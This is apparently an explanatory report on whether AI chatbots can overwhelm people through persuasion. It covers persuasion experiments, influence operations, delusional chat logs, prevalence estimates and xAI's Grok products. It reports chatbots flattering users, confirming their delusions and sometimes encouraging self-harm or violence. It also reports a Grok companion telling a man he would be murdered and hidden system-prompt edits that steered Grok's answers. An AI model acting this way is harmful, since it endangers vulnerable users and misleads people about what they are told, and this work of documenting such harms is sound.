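One objection to Mercier's argument is that evolution did not prepare us for chatbots, just as it did not prepare us for crisps designed by food scientists. Mercier accepts the comparison but thinks it supports him. Even with plentiful cheap food, he says, most overweight people eat only about 10% more calories than they need. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a 10% excess every day can ruin someone's health, and small daily errors of belief might add up too.

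Mercier's theory also allows for more persuasion by AI than his conclusions suggest. He says strong arguments can change minds dramatically, and cites experiments in which people abandon a confident wrong answer to a logic puzzle once someone explains the right one. People ignore mass media partly because they cannot argue with it. A chatbot can answer each objection as it comes, so his theory implies that AI conversations should be much more persuasive than advertisements, and they are.

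Some critics argue that AI defeats people's vigilance. According to *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026), Mercier is right about human speakers, because people who sound fluent and confident risk their reputations if they are wrong. But developers train chatbots to produce text that readers like, so chatbots sound trustworthy without taking that risk. On this view, people's vigilance still works, but the cues it relies on have become unreliable. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, similarly proposes that the qualities that make chatbots useful may also make people less vigilant, even when nobody intends to deceive them.

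The contest with the debaters gives this worry some support, because listeners could seldom spot false claims and felt they had learned just as much from them as from true ones. But this happened with both human and AI partners, which is a problem for Mercier and also for anyone who thinks only machines can mislead people this way. When strangers exchange unfamiliar facts for fifteen minutes, the listener may have nothing to check them against.

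People become more vigilant when they are told about a speaker's possible motives. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that telling people AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut political persuasion by about half. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. People seem to respond more to a speaker's motives than to whether the speaker is an AI, which fits Mercier's theory. But about half of the persuasive effect remained after the warning, which suggests that knowing about the danger is not enough.

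Rival persuaders may also keep opinion from moving far. If both parties in an election have equally good AI, their efforts should largely cancel out, as rival advertising campaigns do now. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI would then hold the advantage, because they can decide which positions their models will promote. This protection is limited to public disputes, because nobody runs an opposing campaign when a chatbot encourages someone to invest in a fraud or leave a marriage.

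Finally, people can choose not to listen. Few voters would spend 15 minutes discussing pension policy with an AI unless a researcher paid them. If AI became known for winning arguments, people might also refuse to engage with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats this refusal as a danger in itself, because a public that distrusted every clever argument would also reject true and important ones.

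The freedom to leave is a good defence against an unwelcome canvasser but a weaker one against something people enjoy, and many already spend hours with chatbots by choice. A more persuasive system would presumably also be better at keeping people interested, so this defence would weaken as AI became more capable.

The case for a ceiling on persuasion is much stronger for a single conversation than for influence that builds up over months or works by controlling what people see. Hardly anyone has tested those other kinds of influence with a capable AI. A far more capable system would probably be somewhat more persuasive in one conversation and might be far more persuasive over a year. The latter is a serious danger, but it is different from the one that "one-shotted" describes.

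### Persuasive power and reach

However persuasive an AI is, it can change the minds only of people it reaches. As a rough guide,

$$\text{total change in opinion} = \text{people reached} \times \text{average change in each}$$

A chatbot that moves 1,000 people by 10 points has the same total effect as an advertisement that moves 100,000 people by a tenth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that messages differ far more in audience size than in persuasiveness, so a campaign may gain more influence from a larger audience than from a better argument.

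Real influence campaigns illustrate the difference. On 8 October 2026, ten days before Musk's post, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported that the company had banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation and an Iranian one. Both operations had access to a model that could write persuasively in many languages, but they still had to work hard for an audience.

The Russians set up a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and that these employees wrote much of what the centre published. The operatives used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT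 for influence campaigns* (NPR, 2026) reports that fakes were a minority of the work. They mostly used it to write reports for their superiors, some of which took credit for events the operatives had nothing to do with.

Their greatest success relied on impersonation, not on a chatbot arguing with anyone. By their own account, they posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A local outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from Poland. OpenAI described this as the widest-reaching influence operation it had come across.

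The Iranian operation depended more on AI. It invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles, and placed almost 100 of the articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. The London-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21. Others appeared on Daily Kos, an American site, in a section where anyone can post without review. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets.

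So persuasive ability can increase reach, since an AI that wins over one editor gains that editor's readers. But the audience belonged to the outlet, and OpenAI found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. This is also a slight reason to doubt that AI agents could manufacture a consensus, because a thousand fake accounts can end up interacting mostly with one another.

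In its first report of this kind in May 2024, OpenAI said the operations it had found had not gained significant traction with real people or reached large audiences (Michigan Public (2024)). The 2026 campaigns did better, but their impact is still hard to judge, because OpenAI sees only the operations that use its products and that it catches, and an article's publication does not show that it changed a reader's mind.

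The companies that make popular chatbots already have an audience, whereas covert operatives have to use or take over someone else's. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with these chatbots every week. If an AI ever becomes persuasive enough to overwhelm people, its maker will not need a front organisation to reach them.

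## Have chatbots already overwhelmed some people, and who is at risk?

After months of talking to a chatbot, some people came to believe that they had worked out how to travel faster than light, that the chatbot was alive, or that they were prophets. A few of them have died. These cases come closer to Musk's prediction than anything in the experiments. But the damage usually built up over weeks or months. Many of the people were also already becoming ill, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm the chatbots caused.

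### What the chat logs contain

The most detailed evidence comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,600 per person, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

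One user talked to a chatbot about the drug DMT, mistaken psychiatric diagnoses and new discoveries in physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Another, who used a chatbot for sexual role play, asked it for a message that would preserve its personality. The user pasted it into one new conversation after another, and the chatbot eventually told the user they had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". A third fell in love with a chatbot, came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and decided to kill the company's employees. That user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

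All 19 people treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed affection for it. Nine of the logs involve grand pseudoscientific theories. Journalists investigated some of the cases and confirmed the real events described in the logs.

The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. After messages about suicide or self-harm, they discouraged it or suggested sources of help 56% of the time, but in about 10% of cases they encouraged or assisted it. When users wrote about violence, the chatbots encouraged them in somewhere between a sixth and a third of cases. (The paper gives both figures. An AI model also did most of the sorting of messages, and it agreed with human readers only 78% of the time, so all the percentages are approximate.)

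These logs show how severe the harm can be, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is. Many of the users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Newspapers usually call these cases "AI psychosis", a term Musk applied to himself and many researchers dislike. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. A delusion is a belief that someone keeps regardless of the evidence against it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that most reported cases feature delusions rather than the other symptoms, so some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

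*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues against treating the cases as a new kind of illness. Delusions have long incorporated the technology of their day. Moore and colleagues cite a work from 1919 on patients with schizophrenia who believed in an "influencing machine", with invisible wires running to their beds. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* does consider the relationship a person can form with a chatbot to be new, since a chatbot, unlike an imaginary machine, can agree with the patient.

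The name could also affect treatment, because a doctor who blames the chatbot might stop looking for other causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to an emergency department with delusions of grandeur, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia, and infections that affect the brain can cause the same mental symptoms.

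Other case reports are just as hard to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with drug-induced mania. A chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but the drugs are a simpler explanation for his illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he entered treatment. Six weeks of medication barely helped, and by then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI. The chatbot probably did not start his illness, though it may have kept it going.

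Hospital records suggest that this pattern is typical. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and became the subject of the delusion in six. It seemed to set off symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three cases.

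Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people at this stage have strange experiences and are "hungry for answers". A chatbot will answer them at any hour, but its answers may be wrong.

### What have the lawsuits established?

On 14 October 2026, four days before Musk's post, eight US state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five more complaints from private plaintiffs that week. The states share lawyers and their complaints share long passages, so they are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones. They allege various offences, many resembling social media claims that Meta had recently settled.

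Some of the private suits are more relevant to Musk's warning. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits on 16 October over mental health harms and the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

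All of these are allegations, and no court seems to have decided after a trial that a chatbot caused a user's delusions or death. Chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote, which may be damning enough. But a defendant is likely to dispute what the user would have done without the chatbot, and the logs can't settle that.

### How many people?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known figures. It estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% write explicitly about possible suicidal plans or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* applies the percentages for psychosis and suicide to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The same calculation gives about 1.2 million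 for emotional attachment. These numbers cannot be added together because some people belong to more than one group.

In a newer study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude responded in a way that could severely distort the user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. In a few of those conversations, users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. If people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the paper's illustrative total, 0.048% would be 48,000 a day.

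The table lists these estimates alongside two studies of medical records, the Vanderbilt study and a Danish study that Aarhus University's *New research* describes.

| Source | What they counted | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible suicidal plans or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |
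| OpenAI | Weekly users with heightened attachment | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs of an adopted distorted belief | 0.048% | about 720 of 1.5 million |
| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients whom chatbot use seemed to harm | 0.07% | 38 of nearly 54,000 |
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use | 0.013% | 28 of 215,712 |

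OpenAI's estimate for psychosis counts people who show symptoms while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so among 800 million people chosen at random, more than 2.5 million would have it. OpenAI would therefore find users with symptoms of psychosis even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

The company also warns that any test for something rare will flag many healthy people. Suppose its detector wrongly flagged only one unaffected user in 2,000. The number of false alarms each week would be

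$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} = 400{,}000$$

which is most of the 560,000. Errors can go the other way too, since people who believe that someone is watching them may be careful about what they type.

The figures for Claude count conversations, so one troubled person could appear many times. They also cover much more than delusions. Among all conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking. A chatbot that calls a user's boyfriend "clearly a narcissist" may distort the user's view of reality without making anyone ill. But Sharma and colleagues could see only what users typed, so they may have missed people who acted on a false belief and never returned to mention it.

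Medical records almost certainly miss most cases, because a case is recorded only if the patient sees a psychiatrist and mentions the chatbot, and the psychiatrist writes it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls its 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. The 0.013% reported by Bergson and colleagues is not really comparable with OpenAI's figures, although they write that the two converge. Their figure is the share of patients whose notes, over more than three years, link worse psychosis to a chatbot, while OpenAI measures the share of users who show symptoms in a single week.

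Even so, the estimates put a rough upper limit on the problem in late 2025. If ChatGPT had caused all 560,000 people to lose touch with reality, that would be a great many people, but fewer than one user in a thousand.

### How a delusion might grow

The process often seems to start with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. This comes partly from post-training, in which developers reward models for replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. In the 19 harmful logs, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the discussion. One chatbot called a user's insight "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

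The chatbot's earlier replies then start to influence its later ones, because the model processes the previous messages, including its own, before writing each reply. Once it has agreed that the user is a prophet, that agreement becomes part of the text it has to continue. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled the influences between users and chatbots in delusional conversations, and found that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to sustain the delusional content than sycophancy did. If that is right, making models less flattering may not be enough, because a model could still stick to a mistake it made earlier in the conversation.

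Chatbots used to start each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Many can now remember details from past conversations, which is convenient for someone planning a holiday but also means that a false belief can carry over. The user who kept pasting in the same message had created a crude version of this memory.

Sharma and colleagues found that the distortions mostly escalated as a conversation went on, with users building on each confirmation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations among the things the company needed to strengthen. Affection may also keep people talking. In the 19 logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, although people enjoying a long conversation may simply be more likely to say something romantic.

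*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes users who sleep badly, withdraw from others and focus more and more narrowly on the chatbot. Lack of sleep can itself trigger mania. As users lose contact with friends and relatives who might object, they hear only the chatbot's agreement and have more time to spend with it.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) give a similar account in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, in which a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with a model's tendency to flatter and make things up. They call the account provisional, which is fair because its support comes mainly from logs and case reports.

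This process is slow, so "worn down" describes most of these people better than "one-shotted". *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes people drifting over days or weeks, and notes that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. The 13-year-old's messages went back three months, and the 19 users averaged about 250 conversations each.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot to change their minds, so it matters how much persuading a model does by default.

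*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) turned 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, including ones on politics and mental health, into questions. AI models played the users, in 15 styles ranging from venting to arguing. Five chatbots replied, with and without instructions to be persuasive, producing 6,000 conversations.

Even without those instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies contained at least one persuasive technique from a list of 40, compared with 63% of popular human replies to the same posts.

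The audit's list of techniques is very broad. The most common was the "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of chatbot replies, and a chatbot can make one just by giving a sensible reason for its advice. The replies were also often long, which leaves more room for techniques. Most importantly, the audit had no real users, so it could not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

In the results on mental health, which are more relevant to delusions, 53% of replies contained encouragement, compared with about 20% overall. Encouragement helps someone who is nervous about seeing a doctor but is dangerous for someone who has decided to stop taking medication, and a chatbot may not be able to distinguish the two. But the chatbots also invited users to reflect in about 21% of replies, compared with 4% when they were instructed to persuade. By that measure, an everyday chatbot is less pushy than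 the ones in the experiments.

### Why is the cause so hard to establish?

Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health. Among those with severe psychological distress, almost half had. So even if chatbots were harmless, people who confide in them would be in worse mental health than other users.

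People can also have delusions about AI without using a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues found another 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but whose records mentioned no chatbot use. Some of the patients who did use chatbots might have become just as ill without them, perhaps with delusions about something else.

The timing of the cases is suggestive but weak evidence. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use, 24 had their interactions recorded after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But that period makes up more than half of the study, and chatbots were far more popular by then. Østergaard also thinks part of the rise in Danish cases reflects greater awareness among the staff who write the notes.

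There are still good reasons to suspect that chatbots worsen some people's mental health. In the logs, chatbots confirmed beliefs that a sensible friend would have questioned. The conspiracy experiments are weaker evidence, because the volunteers generally gave up their new false beliefs once corrected, and people with delusions do not.

Bergson and colleagues want studies that follow people over time and include their chat logs. A more direct test would give volunteers either a flattering or a frank chatbot for several weeks, though no ethics committee should allow that for people in early psychosis. Østergaard argues that we already know enough to call chatbots risky for anyone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That seems right, because advising caution requires much weaker evidence than proving a cause.

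### Could Musk be one of them?

Clinicians can identify some groups at higher risk. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases, lists among them people prone to psychosis, isolated patients and those who resist evidence against their beliefs. In the Vanderbilt study, 25 of the 28 patients had a history of taking psychiatric medication. Musk's remark "I might be one of them" suggests that even a successful person who knows a lot about AI could succumb. In the conspiracy experiments, education and frequent use of AI gave people only modest protection.

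In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations of an AI's predictions affected the judgements of 320 people, about half of whom had a university degree. Participants looked at facts about a person and judged, for example, whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and most also saw a fluent explanation of it by GPT-4o. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their judgements were no more accurate. This happened even though participants learned after every answer whether they had been correct. The experiment does not establish that people with degrees were as easy to sway as everyone else, but it suggests that a well-written explanation can lead people to trust a prediction even when it is wrong.

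Strong prior views do not seem to make people immune to persuasion. Conspiracy believers still shifted a little, though they had more at stake than the opponents who moved furthest in the large British study. Those opponents are a poor test of whether strong views protect people, because they had more room to move and many of them probably held their opinions loosely.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, knew how AI works and still became convinced that a chatbot was sentient. He was testing LaMDA, one of the company's language models, for discriminatory or hateful language, and he came to this belief over months of conversations with it. He made his claim public in June 2022. Google rejected it and dismissed him the following month.

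It is debatable whether LaMDA one-shotted Lemoine. His conviction took months to form, and philosophers still disagree about whether a machine could be conscious, so an unusual opinion on the subject is not a delusion. But he had technical training and sceptical colleagues, and a system much weaker than those of 2026 convinced him of something that most specialists rejected. His case shows that expertise does not always protect people from being convinced in this way, but it cannot show how often this happens to experts.

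Intelligence may not protect people much either. Nearly half of the 19 harmful logs involve grand scientific theories, and someone who has had good ideas before may be especially tempted to believe a chatbot that calls a new one revolutionary. Musk would be an obvious target for that kind of flattery. None of these studies compares AI experts with other people over months of heavy use, so they can't show whether Musk's remark is right. The evidence suggests that knowing about AI offers modest protection, and that being prone to psychosis or mania probably matters much more.

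## How do Musk's own Grok products influence their users?

Musk's company already runs chatbots that check facts on X, flirt with people and handle their email. Some of this influence has done serious harm. A Grok companion called Ani reinforced one man's delusion until he went out at night with a hammer. But Grok's short fact-checks shift people's beliefs about as well as professional ones do. One owner controls all these products and can change what Grok tells everyone by editing a few lines of text.

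### Where people meet Grok

Most people who see Grok on X see it under somebody else's post. A user types "@grok is this true?" and the chatbot answers in public, usually within about a minute. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 of these exchanges from the feature's first weeks, between March and May 2025. About 37% of the requests were for information and 18% were to check a claim. More than three quarters of the users called on Grok only once, and a single short answer is unlikely to overwhelm anyone. Grok's replies also typically reached small audiences.

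Grok's own website and phone apps allow much longer conversations, in private. They also offer AI companions, which are chatbot characters built for friendship, romance or emotional support. The best known is Ani. In October 2025 xAI added Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), the company presents it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "Wokepedia".

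The newest product is Grok Bot, which SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor launched on 11 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Grok Bot is an all-new iPhone and Mac app from SpaceXAI*). Each Bot has its own computer in the cloud, where it signs in to the customer's accounts and works around the clock. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* gives a starting price of $120 a month, but the company's own page, xAI's *Meet Grok Bot*, now lists a plan at $30.

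On 19 October, Grok Bot's official X account announced that iPhone owners could start a voice chat with their Bot by pressing the Action Button, a programmable button on the side of recent models. *Grok Bot Now Works With the iPhone Action Button* (Blake, 2026) reported this about twelve hours after Musk predicted that super-persuasive intelligences would one-shot many people. The timing was probably a coincidence, since companies prepare such features well in advance. By 24 October, Grok Bot was also on Android phones and in two Tesla models, according to *Grok Bot Extends Mobile App Access to iOS and Android Users* (EconoTimes, 2026).

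A Bot could influence its owner without arguing for a view. It joins meetings, remembers earlier conversations and drafts proposals, and xAI advertises that Bots "get started before anyone asks". If the owner reads only the Bot's summary of a long email exchange, the Bot determines what they learn from it. Customers can have the Bot ask for approval before sensitive actions, which helps prevent unwanted purchases but not slanted summaries.

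The design may also encourage trust. Tsai (2026), in *Grok Bot*, quotes John Bai, who says the product began as an attempt to give "an expressive face" to a helper that could use a computer, and that the "sense of presence" survived later changes. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether Grok Bot's friendly face makes people check a Bot's work less often.

### The limbic-system post

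Musk had used the term "one-shot" about AI more than a year before his October 2026 prediction. He wrote on X that "AI is obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system", meaning people's emotions, in a post that TelecomLive's *Elon Musk's bizarre prediction for future* dates to 21 August 2025. He also predicted, "counter-intuitively", that AI would increase the birth rate. According to Futurism, the post ended, "Mark my words. Also, we're gonna program it that way."

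xAI had launched Ani about five weeks earlier, so Musk was probably thinking of people falling for chatbots. If he still had this in mind in October 2026, "super persuasive" may cover emotional attachment as well as argument. The experiments on political opinions would then miss much of what he meant, while the cases of people who fell in love with a chatbot would be more relevant.

Little evidence supports his forecast about births. Futurism objected that chatbot romances are more likely to isolate people than to bring them together, and that birth rates depend on large economic forces such as the cost of raising children. A companion could in principle coach a shy user towards meeting someone, but a user who finds a partner has less reason to keep paying for the companion, so the company would be reducing its own income.

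Musk's remark about programming matters more than his forecast. He may have been joking, and he did not explain what he would program. But if he meant it literally, he was announcing that his company would use its chatbots to influence whether people have children. Most AI companies deny wanting to influence their customers' private lives.

### What the companions reward

When xAI launched the anime character Ani in July 2025, the app scored the user's relationship with her. The score rose as the user chatted with and complimented her, and higher levels unlocked more intimate behaviour and a more revealing outfit. Video games use the same method to keep people playing, but Ani's users earn points for showing affection to a machine, whether or not the conversations do them any good.

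In the 19 harmful chat logs, people tended to talk longer after a romantic message. A score gives users another reason to stay, and those who have spent weeks reaching a high level would give up that progress by leaving.

Other Grok characters had more openly persuasive instructions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for characters including a therapist, a doctor, a conspiracy theorist and Ani. The conspiracy theorist's instructions were to convince users of theories such as "a secret global cabal" controlling the world.

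That is close to what Grok 4 did effectively in the experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. Someone who chooses a conspiracy theorist from a menu presumably expects entertainment, which should make the arguments easier to dismiss. But people who already half believe such theories may be the most likely to choose it, and the volunteers in the experiment half believed them too.

### The man with the hammer

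The best-documented case of harm from a Grok product, which the BBC investigated, involves Adam Hourican, a father of about 50 in Northern Ireland. After several weeks of long conversations, the Grok character Ani told him that xAI had hired a company to watch him and that its agents were coming to kill him. PC Gamer quotes one of the messages: "They're going to make it look like suicide." Late one night in mid-August 2025, within about a week of Musk's limbic-system post, Hourican picked up a hammer and went outside to fight, but found the street empty.

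The OECD incident database entry *AI Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (2026) says that the chatbot convinced the user he was in danger. Other details make the cause less clear. Hiru News, which carries what appears to be the BBC's text, reports that a large drone hovered over his house for two weeks and that his phone passcode suddenly stopped working. Ani told him the drone belonged to the surveillance company. He also smoked cannabis occasionally, although he had decided to cut back at the time.

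Even so, this is stronger evidence against a chatbot than most of the hospital cases. Hourican had no history of psychosis, according to Futurism, and the idea that he was about to be murdered came from Ani. A friend who heard about the drone might have suggested that it belonged to a neighbour. Hourican recovered after looking up similar stories and realising what had happened to him, so the belief could be corrected. Like most such delusions, it took weeks to form.

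A second user, whom the Pulitzer Center identifies as Jim, had a similar experience without the threats. Grok's replies praised even his wildest ideas and never contradicted him. He began to feel connected to Grok when he was away from it, and on walks he saw lines of code running before his eyes. His partner, Megan, said she could see the decline in hindsight but had not understood it at the time.

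Some experimental evidence suggests that Grok is worse than its competitors, which two stories alone cannot establish. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis and compared how several chatbots responded. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Google's Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user. At one point Grok told the user that "slipping is the point".

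*DelusionEval* (2026) describes what seems to be this study, by Nicholls and colleagues, who built all their test material from one simulated conversation and sorted 200 items by hand. One invented patient is a narrow basis for ranking chatbots, and companies have since replaced most of the models, but the result fits what Hourican and Jim reported. It is unclear how many other Grok users have had such experiences, because the best-known estimates of delusions among chatbot users cover ChatGPT and Claude.

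Grok has also faced complaints about harms other than persuasion. In November 2026, two Democratic state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the chatbot's ability to create sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

### How can an owner steer a chatbot?

The fastest way for a company to change the opinions a chatbot expresses is to edit its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user types anything. Because the same instructions go into every conversation, one employee can alter millions of answers in an afternoon, without retraining the model and without any user seeing the change.

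In May 2025, Grok began telling people on X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to posts about something else. Musk was born in South Africa and often shares claims of violence against white people there. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that xAI essentially confirmed the leading theory, that someone had changed the system prompt. The company blamed an unauthorised change and promised to publish its prompts and monitor Grok around the clock. In a similar incident in February, an instruction led Grok to disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

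People noticed the May change within hours because it was so clumsy. A prompt that slightly changed the answers to questions about South Africa, and affected no others, might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the prompts makes such a change harder to hide, as long as the published version is the one in use.

In the worst episode, in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed the instruction within days. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was not surprised. He said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. An instruction that seems to encourage frankness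 can therefore bring out bigotry in the training data.

xAI later gave a fuller explanation. It said that an update had left Grok prone to copying the views in users' posts, including extremist ones, because old instructions had asked it to match a post's tone. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News also observed that Grok almost always mimics the user's tone and language. If xAI's account is right, extremist users did much of the steering, and the owner's mistake was to make Grok so easy to steer. The reputation has lasted. In September 2026 Tsai quoted the technology writer Dare Obasanjo, who had heard good things about Grok Bot but said, "as a point of principle I don't use MechaHitler".

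A chatbot's search results can also influence its answers. Days after the antisemitic posts, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, told the Associated Press that anyone could "watch it literally do a search on X" for what Musk had written (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI said nobody had asked the model to do this. By the company's account, the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it searched for the company's or Musk's position.

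That explanation is plausible, and in a way more worrying than a secret order, because it would mean a chatbot can pick up its owner's politics just by knowing who the owner is. xAI responded by adding instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt that includes instructions to represent its own identity, "not an externally-defined one", whatever searches about Grok turn up. Grok must also reject any vulgar posts by earlier versions of itself. On subjective political questions, it may ignore a user's demand for a partisan reply and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

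In *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue*, the charity Full Fact praises xAI for publishing the prompts but doubts that such repairs are enough. It argues that editing prompts changes a model's style more than its substance, which comes from the training data, and that no engineer can foresee every combination of inputs. The May episode is a partial counterexample, because that prompt greatly changed the substance of Grok's answers. But Full Fact is right that fixing one failure can easily cause another.

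Training is slower and more expensive, and it is much harder for outsiders to inspect, but they can compare versions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports on 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and another 250 with Grok 4.3 in July, in which simulated users stated their politics. Grok mostly avoided answering liberal and undecided users. When Grok 3 did answer, its replies averaged 9.2 on the study's stance scale with strongly liberal users and about 5 with moderately liberal ones. For Grok 4.3, the averages were 4.4 and about 5.

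So the older model seems to have tailored its opinions to the user much more than the newer one did, at least for these two groups. Each average is based on only 22 to 44 answers, scored by an AI model. The comparison also doesn't show whether xAI intended the change. But a strongly liberal user who asked the same question in both months could have received quite different opinions, with no notice that anything had changed.

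Grokipedia gives its owner another way to influence people, because they consult an encyclopedia without thinking of it as a chatbot. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Grokipedia's articles on American and British legislators with Wikipedia's and found that a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations were to high-quality sources. Grokipedia's article on the British politician Keir Starmer includes an accusation about his time as chief prosecutor that Musk has also made. The researchers had the impression that Grokipedia gives more space to controversies and bias, but they say this needs further work.

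### Does Grok simply repeat Musk's opinions?

In November 2025 Grok began praising Musk absurdly. Users collected replies that rated him fitter than the basketball star LeBron James and placed him among the greatest minds in history. Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving. Many users were certainly trying to get silly answers, but that does not fully explain why Grok gave them so readily. Training on large amounts of admiring material from X might be part of the reason.

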